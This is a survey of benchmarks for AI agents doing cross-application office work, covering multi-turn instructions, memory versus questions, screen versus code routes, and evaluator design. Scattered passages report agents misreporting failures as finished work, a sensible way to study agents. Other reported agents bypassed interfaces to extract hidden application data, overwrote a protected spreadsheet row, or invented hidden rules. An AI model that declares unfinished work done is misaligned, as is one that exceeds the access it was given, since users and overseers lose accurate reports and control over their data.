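Newer models still lose accuracy, though less than before on some tasks. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026, the average drop was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

In September, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, Intent-Eval, which reused 414 of Laban's questions. Eight models averaged 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it was split across several messages. The eight include some small and old models, so the results for the two best-known recent ones are more informative. The totals in the last row are calculated from the results for each kind of task.

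| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |
| Arithmetic | 95.1% | 76.7% | 95.1% | 65.0% |
| Tool calls | 86.5% | 41.3% | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| Database queries | 94.4% | 43.0% | 94.4% | 42.1% |
| All 414 tasks | 93.0% | 63.0% | 95.4% | 61.1% |

In programming, the problem has nearly gone for GPT-5.6 Luna. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long coding conversations may be the reason.

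The low scores on tool calls and database queries seem to come partly from a limit in the test. Five of the eight models, though they differ in strength, score 42% or 43% on the database queries given in pieces. On tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beats GPT-5.6 Luna by 14 points. Intent-Eval scores only the last reply, so a model that made the right call a turn earlier and then just confirmed it might get no credit. The arithmetic scores are probably a better guide to how much the problem persists, because they do differ between models of different strength.

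Intent-Eval also tested what happens when the user changes their mind. In one version of each conversation, the user proposes a change and accepts it. In another, the user proposes the same change but then rejects it, which leaves the task unchanged. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it, compared with the same conversation without a proposal. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. The models had trouble separating what the user had said from what still applied, a skill that Task 035 requires.

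Repetition made this worse. Four models lost an average of 20.8 points when the user proposed and rejected four changes in a row. A user who thinks aloud while an agent works could therefore hurt its performance a lot, even if the task ends up unchanged.

Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on their own behavior when given complete instructions, and reports that this largely closes the gap caused by incomplete requests. In a related method, Chen and colleagues trained models that see the whole conversation to match frozen copies of themselves that see only the requirements that still apply. This raised the average accuracy of four small models from 40.3% to 51.1%, with the largest gains on tool calls. Nobody has yet shown the same improvement in an agent that also has to find and undo its earlier work on a screen.

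Spreading instructions over several messages doesn't always hurt performance. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, found that some models, such as GPT-4o, did better over several turns than with all the instructions in one message, while others did worse. A website can be built one feature at a time, so each message can be a manageable step, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the meaning of everything before it. But the models often overwrote an earlier feature when adding a new one.

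### Details the agent should remember

A user who says "change the group meeting to the time we agreed" hasn't stated the time, but may be annoyed if the agent asks for it, because it is in yesterday's messages on the same phone. When a missing detail is in the user's past activity, the agent should look it up.

*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 118 vague requests on Android phones. In one, the agent must call the repairman that a friend recommended. In another, it must set an alarm to match the cooking time in a recipe the user opened earlier. The missing details are in 29 recordings of phone use, each 100 to 800 steps long, in which people switch between apps, get distracted and come back to things. The agent processes the recording before it sees the request, so it can't know which details will matter.

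An agent might also complete such a task by opening one app after another until it finds the answer. To tell this from memory, Liu and colleagues weight each success by the length of the route:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(a_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $s_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 if not, and $\ell_i$ and $a_i$ are the number of steps taken by a person and by the agent. An agent that completes a task in 20 steps when a person takes 10 gets half credit.

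GPT-5.5 scored 15.7% on this measure without the recordings and 66.9% with AppMem, a memory method that Liu and colleagues propose. AppMem goes through the recording ten steps at a time and writes an entry for each app, noting what the user did and when, exact details such as prices and names, and whether the user had finished. If the user returns to something unfinished, AppMem updates the old entry. When a request comes in, the agent works out which apps are relevant, reads their entries, and checks other apps only if something is still missing.

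Most of the gain comes from having any record at all. A plain running summary raised GPT-5.5's score by 42 points to 57.6%, and AppMem's structure added another 9.3 points. The structure helped more for weaker models and for longer histories.

Liu and colleagues also compared remembering with asking in an experiment with Qwen3.5-397B. The simulated user had forgotten the details and could give only rough hints about where to look.

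| What the agent could use | Tasks completed | Efficiency on completed tasks | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither history nor questions | 13.6% | 0.72 | 9.7% |
| Questions to a forgetful user | 39.0% | 0.62 | 24.1% |
| Running summary of the history | 35.6% | 0.82 | 29.3% |
| AppMem | 52.5% | 0.90 | 47.1% |

The agent completed more tasks by asking the user than by using the summary, but it took more steps. The comparison favors memory because the user has forgotten the answer and the recordings contain every missing fact by design. A user who remembered the meeting time could have supplied it in one message. The efficiency column counts only the agent's steps. It leaves out the time the user spends answering, which counts against asking, and the drawbacks of letting an agent record everything a person does on their phone, which count against memory.

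Even with AppMem, Qwen3.5-397B lacked the necessary information in 33.1% of the tasks. An agent could check its memory first and ask the user only if the information isn't there, but Liu and colleagues didn't test memory and questions together.

An agent's memory can't contain a decision the user hasn't made yet, such as whether to accept a caterer's discount. It may also be out of date, so the agent should take two minutes to confirm a friend's address from last spring before sending something expensive there.

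### The cost of asking too much

People delegate work so that they can stop thinking about it. If each question takes two minutes to answer, an agent that asks ten takes up 20 minutes of its user's time on a job the user could have done in 96 minutes, the median in *OSWorld 2.0*. The user also has to stay near the computer. Many people would rather do the job themselves or accept an occasional mistake, such as a wrong template.

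Sun and colleagues scored both the number and the quality of questions. They counted a question as bad if it asked for something the user had already said, asked about something the agent should decide alone, asked the user to choose without showing the options, or asked permission for a trivial step such as clicking a confirm button. The table gives the share of questions without these faults and the share of missing details the agent recovered by asking.

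| Agent | Acceptable questions | Missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.9% | 2.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Fairy with Gemini 3 Flash | 73.7% | 17.7% |
| Fairy with UI-TARS-7B | 68.6% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues call the agents "polite but lazy" because they asked few questions, which were mostly fine but recovered very little. The version of Fairy that recovered the most also asked more bad questions than the two simpler agents. Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between asking enough and asking well, but it may not be strict, since the other version of Fairy (last row) did worse on both counts.

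A capable agent can also ask a question that seems necessary but isn't. In the visa task, the student answered Opus 4.7's message with a new certificate for $18,000. The agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder under a random name, and that its account number and dates matched the old certificate, so it wrote to the student again to point this out. In a real visa application, a warning about a possibly forged document would be worth a minute of the applicant's time. Here the odd folder and file name were probably side effects of how the test delivers the simulated user's files, so the agent questioned a user who had done nothing wrong.

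Questions may also reduce accuracy without the user noticing. In some Intent-Eval conversations, the user only asked two questions about an existing requirement and changed nothing, yet accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58% on programming tasks, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost one point. The user, not the agent, asked these questions, and the conversations were in plain text, so the figure may not apply to an agent that asks a question and gets an answer it needs.

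If it did carry over, the average time lost by asking about the report template would rise from two minutes to 4.6, because a 4.4-point higher risk of an hour's rework adds about 2.6 minutes. An agent that is 80% sure should still ask, because guessing would lose 12 minutes on average, but one that is 95% sure should now go ahead, because guessing would lose three.

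## Working through the screen or through code and connectors

Once the manager has confirmed that €1,610 is right, the agent can enter the amount in the payments spreadsheet in two ways. It can open the spreadsheet program, click the cell, type the amount and save, as a person would. Or it can change the data directly, without using the visible interface.

An agent with direct access can edit a file on disk with a script, or ask an application to make the change through its API, the set of commands the application accepts from other programs. A connector packages API requests as ready-made tools, with descriptions that the model can read. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In an example from *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen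 but only one call to an MCP tool.

An agent that works through the screen can use any program a person can, including old portals that have no API. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* describes this as the attraction for businesses, since they may not need to build connectors for every system. The drawback, according to *VISUALSKILL* (2026), is that every step depends on the model reading the screen correctly.

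### The case that clicking is the problem

Copying a number from an email to a spreadsheet is trivial for a computer, but it is hard for an agent that has to open a window, scroll, read pixels, click a small target and wait, then repeat this in the next program. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, 27.4% of all actions were clicks and 13.9% were waiting. Small errors add up over hundreds of steps, so one argument for using code is that a script that replaced most of the steps would remove most of the trouble with cross-application work.

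The best way to test this is to give agents the same tasks by both routes. Artificial Analysis did so in December 2026 with 52 office tasks. Each task gives the agent a short brief and some Office files to edit in Excel, Word or PowerPoint for the web. In the browser runs, the agent saw only screenshots, with no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. It couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page source either, because Office draws much of its interface as an image. Most tasks allowed 120 rounds, with 50 more if the agent had to deliver a second file. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

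GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. They lost most of their missing points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

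In the other set of runs, the agents had the same briefs and files, but instead of a browser they had only tools for running code, viewing an image and finishing the task. The top models scored two to three points higher than in the browser, close to full marks. Cost differed much more. A Terra attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser.

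The savings were larger on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis also wrote 25 banking tasks based on a scenario in *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, its test of multi-week office projects. The tasks have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 rounds each. Using code cut their cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, probably because a script can read ten files in one action, while a browser agent has to scroll through each one.

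So the argument is right about cost but not about success on these tasks. The best models can now operate office software through a browser almost perfectly. The same models do clearly worse on long workflows that cross applications, which suggests that clicking isn't the only obstacle. The 52 tasks come with their files and a brief, so the agent has little to find and few conflicts to settle.

### Who gains from extra tools

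Models that are bad at clicking gain much more from direct access. Jia and colleagues gave agents 158 MCP tools for seven applications and let them choose between a tool and an ordinary click at every step. They judged that tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks they used from the original OSWorld more efficient. The figures below are averages of three runs with a 50-step limit.

| Agent | Completed, screen only | Completed, screen and tools | Average steps, screen only | Average steps, screen and tools |
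|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Agent S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

The tools roughly doubled the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could barely use a mouse, and added two or three points to the scores of the two best agents. Qwen2.5-VL was poor at using both the screen and the tools, and its score hardly improved. All these models are from 2025. Since the best agents gained little, the best models of late 2026 should gain even less on short tasks.

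Showing an agent more tools at once can lower its success rate. Normally the harness showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the descriptions of all 158 tools, its success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. This matters for cross-application work, where the agent may need tools for several programs. Combining tools was also hard. Claude 4 Sonnet completed only 16.7% of the tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, though it completed none of them through the screen alone.

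Jia and colleagues also report that even the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%, and conclude that models are poor at using tools. The rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it counts a task only if the agent both chose the expected route (a tool where one helps, no tool where none does) and completed the task. It therefore cannot exceed the success rate. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it took the expected route in about 84% of its successes. The rate does not show how the model chose its route in the tasks it failed.

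### Commands that nobody has built

An agent using direct access can do only what its tools allow. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. For each task, screen agents and command-line agents had the same instruction, starting state and final check. Screen agents could only click, scroll and type. Command-line agents had to use "skills", a library of commands written for each application, and could not edit the output files directly.

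The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks in an average of 456 seconds. The best command-line agent, which ran the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% in 188 seconds. The three models tested both ways all completed far fewer tasks from the command line. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% to 24.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 55.9% to 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.1% to 25.2%.

The command library was the main reason. Zhou and colleagues compared the skills with the final checks and found that the skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of them. They had GPT-5.5 repair the library until it covered every check, then reran the tasks.

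| Kind of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Video calls | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

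The repaired commands beat the screen overall and were nearly three times as fast. This is the best evidence that the screen holds agents back, but the command-line agent had a large advantage because GPT-5.5 saw the grading code while making the repairs. Zhou and colleagues call the result an upper bound for this reason. *OSWorld-MCP* has a milder version of the same problem. Some of its tools began as solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, although reviewers removed those that suited only one task.

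The agent failed 30.7% of the tasks even when it had a command for every check. Screen agents didn't fail mainly because they lacked instructions either. When Zhou and colleagues added the exact menu paths and dialog steps to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4 worked about 20% faster, but its completion rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

Which route is better depends on the task. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. Every command-line agent succeeded, while the screen agents reached their step limit with most of the pages, labels or connectors missing. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an audio file. The screen agents all did this through the program's label menu, while the command-line agents all failed because their commands didn't reliably create the labels. Each task stays within one application, as the benchmark's published examples generally do, so the results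 are evidence about operating a single program and only indirect evidence about moving between programs.

### Rules that only the application shows

When a person types into a spreadsheet, the program can block changes to a locked cell, reject an entry that isn't on a permitted list, and recalculate every formula that depends on the new number. A script that edits the file directly bypasses these checks and the recalculation.

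Suppose the payments spreadsheet checks typed budget names against a list and uses a formula to flag payments that need a second signature. A person who types "Trainings" instead of "Training" sees an error at once, but a script can write the wrong name without any warning. A script that changes €1,840 to €1,610 doesn't run the formula. Until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file, the stored flag may be out of date or missing, and another system that reads it could request a signature that is no longer needed.

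GPT-5.5 ran into this kind of trouble in *OSWorld 2.0*, most plainly when it overwrote the protected row in the purchase-order workbook of Task 035. In Task 058, the user wanted a Morph transition, which makes objects glide from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 generated the frames of the animation as images, which can look similar, but the user can't edit them as a transition. In a video task, it aimed for a similar-looking clip when the user needed an edited timeline. Working through the interface doesn't always prevent this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the presentation program in Task 058 but also produced pictures that only approximated the effect.

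The application also fills in details that nobody mentions. When someone adds an object from a menu, the program automatically gives it a default name and identifier, while an agent using commands has to provide them. Zhou and colleagues found agents that built the right object but guessed the wrong identifier, and others that made up hidden rules because no command would show them the real ones.

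Using an API is usually safer than editing a file because the application can reject an invalid request. But it will still accept a valid entry that is wrong for reasons recorded elsewhere, such as a payment of €1,840 when a later email reduced the price.

Direct access can also let an agent reach things the user never meant to expose. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%, mostly after running into an obstacle. Some of these shortcuts are harmless, and test designers have to decide which ones deserve credit.

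### Choosing a route and keeping to it

The same paper reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the interface. When both could batch their actions, GPT-5.5 made about 150 tool calls per task and Opus 4.7 made nearly 600. Their partial scores were almost the same, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. This suggests that clicking is not the main obstacle, since GPT-5.5 mostly avoided it.

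GPT-5.5 did well where the data had a clear structure, and worse where a constraint was visible on the screen but not in the files. Some tasks could be solved either through the screen or through code and connectors. Others required an exact final format, and any agent that didn't check its output did badly on them, whichever route it took.

MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus often switched between code and the interface without settling on either. *OSWorld 2.0* calls this "churn" and reports the highest rates for these two models, 24% for MiniMax M3 and 18% for Qwen 3.7-Plus. They also had the most runs with no credit, 45% for MiniMax M3, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The paper treats this indecision as a cause of failure.

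Switching between code and the screen may cause errors. If an agent edits a file with a script while a program has it open, the program may still hold the old version, and saving from there overwrites the script's changes. An agent that abandons a half-finished script and starts again on the screen also has to work out which changes have already taken effect.

But the figures come from one run per model, and the models that switched most were also the weakest. Failure may cause the switching, because an agent that can't make progress is likely to try something else. Using both routes isn't harmful in itself, since Opus 4.7 did so throughout. It seems to have used each for different parts of the work, while MiniMax M3 went back and forth between them.

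### Office workflows without a screen

AutomationBench, Zapier's test of work across business applications, doesn't use a screen. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, every task starts with a small simulated company and a single request. The agent has one tool that searches about 500 API commands by keyword and returns the five best matches, and another that sends an API request. It has up to 50 steps and can't ask questions. A program then checks the company's data, not the agent's account of its work.

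In one task, the sales team has closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal, and the agent must mark it as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. The customer database also contains deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The spreadsheets list two exchange rates for the euro, 1.10 from January 10 and 1.30 from January 25, and two tiers for the customer, Mid-Market from December and Enterprise from January. Under the routing policy, which is in an email, Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and also to the support escalation team if the customer has a serious open case. This customer has one, but it is filed under the parent company.

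The correct result is a notice of $156,000 (€120,000 × 1.30), sent to both teams. Three of the six conditions in the check rule out particular recipients, so an agent that emails everyone fails. The agent doesn't need a mouse for any of this, but it still has to find the policy, tell current rows from old ones and email the answer.

Scores have risen quickly. In September, the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Zapier notes that the Fable 5.1 figure is a joint result, because Opus 5 was used on 260 of the 657 tasks when Fable 5.1's safety filter blocked a step. By November, the best models passed just over half of the tasks.

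The leading model on Zapier's page in early December varied by department. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was first in sales (59.0%), marketing (68.0%) and finance (65.0%), and tied for first with Gemini 4 Carbon in operations (68.0%). Gemini 4 Carbon led in support (46.0%), and GPT-6.2 Astra led in human resources (43.3%). Even a company that used the best model for each department would get about 58% of the tasks done correctly.

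Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks but scores them more leniently. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that it splits Zapier's nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 per task, into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must not be broken. The distinction is useful because an agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails. On the *AutomationBench-AA* page, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of objectives, but scores 77.8% when only objectives completed without breaking a guardrail count. Its strict pass rate in Anthropic's November table is 53.9%, so it leaves nearly half the workflows with something missing or something that shouldn't be there.

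Long chains of clicks don't explain these failures. In the July runs, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 14 rounds per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 25, a small fraction of what either needs on *OSWorld 2.0*. The test measures more than judgment, though, because the API route also requires agents to find the right command among 500. Scores rose from 18.1% to 53.9% with the same route, so the gains came from better models.

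### What direct access removes and what it leaves

Direct access through code and connectors largely removes clicking errors and makes work faster and cheaper. However, clicking errors were already rare for the strongest models on short tasks, and agents that work through the screen are also getting faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

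Working through code also helps with reading, because code gets the exact value of a spreadsheet cell. In the browser test, misread values caused 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. But a scanned receipt is an image, so the agent can misread it whether it works through the screen or through code.

Finding the right source remains hard. Zapier describes agents that give up when the first search returns nothing, or look in the customer database for something that is in a spreadsheet. Others process part of a list and report on it as if they had finished. The agent also has to reconcile the sources it finds. An API returns the exchange rates of 1.10 and 1.30 with equal precision, so the agent has to notice their dates.

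Agents that work through APIs are no better at noticing that a task has gone wrong. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points in the Artificial Analysis office test, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. In one Zapier analysis of its own test, Opus wrongly declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A script can compare every row of a sheet with its source in a second, but the agent has to decide to run it. Retrying is a poor substitute for checking, because for four models in the office test, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time.

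Whether an agent works through the screen or through code and connectors, it still has to judge when to ask the user a question, and it may need a decision that the user hasn't made yet. AutomationBench doesn't test this because it forbids questions. OpenAI says that Astra, in its Codex software, can send a question and continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, while holding back consequential decisions until the user replies. An agent could do this equally well through either route.

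## Designing a test that spans applications

A test of cross-application work can let the agent use either the graphical interface or code, because the evaluator mainly checks the result. The harder part is designing a task whose result depends on facts from several applications, and an evaluator that accepts all correct results and no wrong ones.

### Finding a real workflow

Companies rarely publish complete workflows because these tend to contain private data and depend on in-house tools. *OSWorld 2.0* tried four ways of collecting them. About 90% of its final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, then drafted tasks from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but took too much effort. Questionnaires produced few, because respondents misjudged how complex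 a task should be and rarely supplied missing details later. A language model produced ideas quickly, but they often came with unrealistic files and grading that didn't account for other valid solutions.

So most of the tasks come from people who had studied the work but don't do it for a living. That is probably good enough for filing an expense claim, but less so for designing a circuit board or working with a medical image. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the 2026 audit of benchmark verdicts, argues that professionals should write the acceptance criteria as well as the workflows, and that almost no benchmark checks whether the profession would accept the result.

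Test designers also need to screen draft tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on rented business software, rates each draft from 1 to 3 on several scales. A draft gets 1 for naturalness if it combines applications only to increase the number used, and 3 if there is a business reason for every switch between them. It gets 3 for dependency only if earlier results determine later inputs, and 3 for verifiability only if every checkpoint has an explicit expected value.

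### A refund spread over three applications

Suppose a company bought 40 desk lamps from a supplier, Harlow Lighting, and some arrived broken. The user asks an agent to work out how much Harlow still owes for the broken lamps, add the amount to the refunds sheet, mark the order as awaiting refund, and email the amount to Harlow's accounts department.

The designer puts one fact in each application:

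- **Email:** Harlow's latest message accepts that 8 lamps on order 2291 were broken. It replaces an older message that accepted 6.
- **Order system:** The company paid €35 per lamp. The catalog now lists the same lamp at €39.
- **Refunds sheet:** Harlow has already paid back €70 on this order.

If $n$ is the number of lamps, $p$ the price and $x$ the amount already repaid, Harlow owes

$$A = np - x = 8 \times 35 - 70 = 210 \text{ euros}.$$

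Everything else on the machine has to fit these facts. *OSWorld 2.0* builds each task around one user profile, with names, dates, amounts and message histories that agree across applications. In the refund task, the complaint has to come after the delivery, and Harlow's address must match in the order system and the inbox. The older email is a deliberate conflict with a clear resolution. An accidental conflict, such as an order system that lists prices before tax and a sheet that records refunds after tax, would leave two defensible answers.

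### Checking that the task needs all three applications

The designer has to show that the complete evidence leads to one answer, and that removing the evidence from any one application leaves the answer undetermined. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), which tests teams of agents that each hold part of the evidence, uses a program to confirm that the full evidence determines a unique answer and that the answer becomes undetermined without what one necessary team member knows.

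To check whether a task needs the facts in an application, the designer should remove those facts and leave the program working. Blanking the €70 entry in the refunds sheet is a better test than deleting the whole sheet, because deleting it would leave the agent nowhere to enter the result and make the task impossible even if the sheet held nothing useful.

| Fact removed | What the agent can still work out |
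|---|---|
| 8 lamps (email) | $35n - 70$ |
| €35 per lamp (order system) | $8p - 70$ |
| €70 repaid (refunds sheet) | $280 - x$ |

Each row still contains an unknown, so the agent can only guess or report that something is missing.

A test designer can easily make an application unnecessary by accident. If the entry in the sheet read "2 lamps, €70", the agent could divide to get the price of one lamp without opening the order system. A default value can have the same effect. If Harlow had paid nothing back, an agent that never opened the sheet would assume that and be right.

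A paired version of the task reveals both problems. The designer changes €70 to €105 and nothing else, so the correct answer becomes €175. An agent that ignores the sheet will answer €280 both times. An agent that has memorized the published answer will get the first version right and the second wrong. The designer can do the same with the number of lamps and the price, changing each separately.

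A task can also be flawed because it requires something the agent has no way to know. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work across devices, requires that the agent be able to derive every checked outcome from information it can see. It lists several ways a plausible task can break this rule or a related one: the designer forgot to put a fact in the environment, the device doesn't support a necessary operation, a file has the right extension but doesn't open in its application, or the evaluator enforces a requirement that the instruction doesn't mention.

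### Hosting copies of web services

The inbox and the order system would normally be websites. Live websites change their layout, block automated visitors and keep whatever the last agent entered. In the same audit, 5 of the 23 failures from AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, were not the agent's fault. The causes included search engines that had stopped working and tests meant to block bots.

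*OSWorld 2.0* therefore hosts its own 31 websites, including copies of email, banking and team chat services. Each site keeps its data in a structured text file. A set-up script loads the starting data before each run. Afterwards, the evaluator reads the data and any files the agent uploaded, and a reset restores the starting data. A browser cookie keeps parallel runs from changing each other's data. The copies have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up at the real service.

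The designer also has to freeze the rest of the machine, since an update to the spreadsheet program can move a menu or change a file format. When a task needs a correction, *OSWorld 2.0* publishes a new release that pins the tasks, the website code and the machine image, and leaves the old release unchanged.

### Defining the correct final state

The refund task has three visible results: a row in the sheet, a status in the order system and a sent email. The designer can divide these into five checkpoints with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If $c_i$ is 1 when checkpoint $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the partial score and binary completion are

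$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad B = \prod_i c_i.$$

In the two invented runs below, the agent does everything except update the order in Run A, and in Run B it relies on the older email and calculates 6 × 35 − 70 = €140.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a new row for order 2291 | 0.15 | Pass | Pass |
| The amount in that row is €210 | 0.30 | Pass | Fail |
| Order 2291 has the status "awaiting refund" | 0.15 | Fail | Pass |
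| An email has gone to Harlow's accounts department | 0.10 | Pass | Pass |
| The email gives €210 as the amount owed | 0.30 | Pass | Fail |
| **Partial score** | | **0.85** | **0.40** |
| **Binary completion** | | **0** | **0** |

Over the two runs, the average partial score is 62.5% and binary completion is 0%. The partial score correctly ranks Run A higher, but 0.40 is generous to Run B, which asked the supplier for €70 too little. A stricter designer would give no credit for an email with the wrong amount. *Trace2World*, by Wang and colleagues, avoids partial credit for such cases by counting a cross-application task as successful only if the results in both applications, the values passed between them and the final decision are all correct.

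The checkpoints should also accept every answer that the instruction allows. The amount could be "210", "€210.00" or a formula that gives 210, and the email could be a reply or a new message. The row should pass whether the agent typed it or added it with a script, because the user didn't say how to add it.

### Final states, intermediate goals and model judges

A final-state check is easy to run and repeatable, and it works whichever route the agent takes. But it gives no credit for progress that doesn't show up in the final state. If an agent finds all three facts but runs out of steps before writing anything, it scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

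OSWorld-Pro, a September 2026 benchmark with over 2,800 subgoals, grades intermediate steps. Each task has about nine subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. In the refund task, the subgoals might be to find the number of accepted lamps, the price and the earlier repayment, then to complete the row, the order status and the email. A subgoal should specify the fact to find rather than the clicks used to find it, because an agent that searches the mailbox with a script may never open Harlow's message on the screen.

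People needed 5 to 20 hours to label the subgoals in one run, so OSWorld-Pro tested whether a model could do it. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each whole run with its screenshots and agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Judging all 305 runs cost about $250. The model was much worse at two other questions. On a 100-point agreement measure, it scored 74.7 for whether a single step made progress, against 94.1 for a person, and 61.9 for whether a subgoal was possible at all, against 91.6. A test designer should therefore use a model only to judge whether the agent reached each subgoal.

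Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, against a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The gap can't show the effect of the scoring method because the tasks differ too much, with OSWorld-Pro tasks using 3.45 applications on average and the original ones 1.34. Opus 5 also scored below Opus 4.8 (77.7%), Opus 4.7 (76.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (76.4%), which is more puzzling because it is well ahead of Opus 4.8 on the final states of long workflows. On the 109 tasks that need at least four applications, Opus 5 scored 70.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, a difference of about 14 tasks. Opus 5 may have produced worse results on these tasks, or it may have reached good results by routes that skipped some subgoals. Checking the final states of the same runs would show which happened.

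Some final results need judgment, such as whether the email to Harlow is polite or an edited photo looks right. *OSWorld 2.0* uses model judges for 11.53% of the total score and for no more than half of the score on any task. Code checks the rest of its checkpoints, which average 27.25 per task. The judges answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving grades. On prepared results from 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints, and the weakest of four candidate judges agreed on 93.0%.

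A 1.5% error rate is good for a judge, but the errors add up over a benchmark. If the judged checkpoints have average weights, a typical task has about three of them, and the judge would get at least one wrong in almost 5% of tasks.

Model judges are least suitable for anything that code can compare. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a 500-task test of agents that use connectors. When given the same answer twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. In the refund task, code should check the €210.

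### When the evaluator rejects good work

The July 2026 audit that found 15.3% of failure verdicts wrong covered 150 public runs with their screenshots. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled every run. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
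|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
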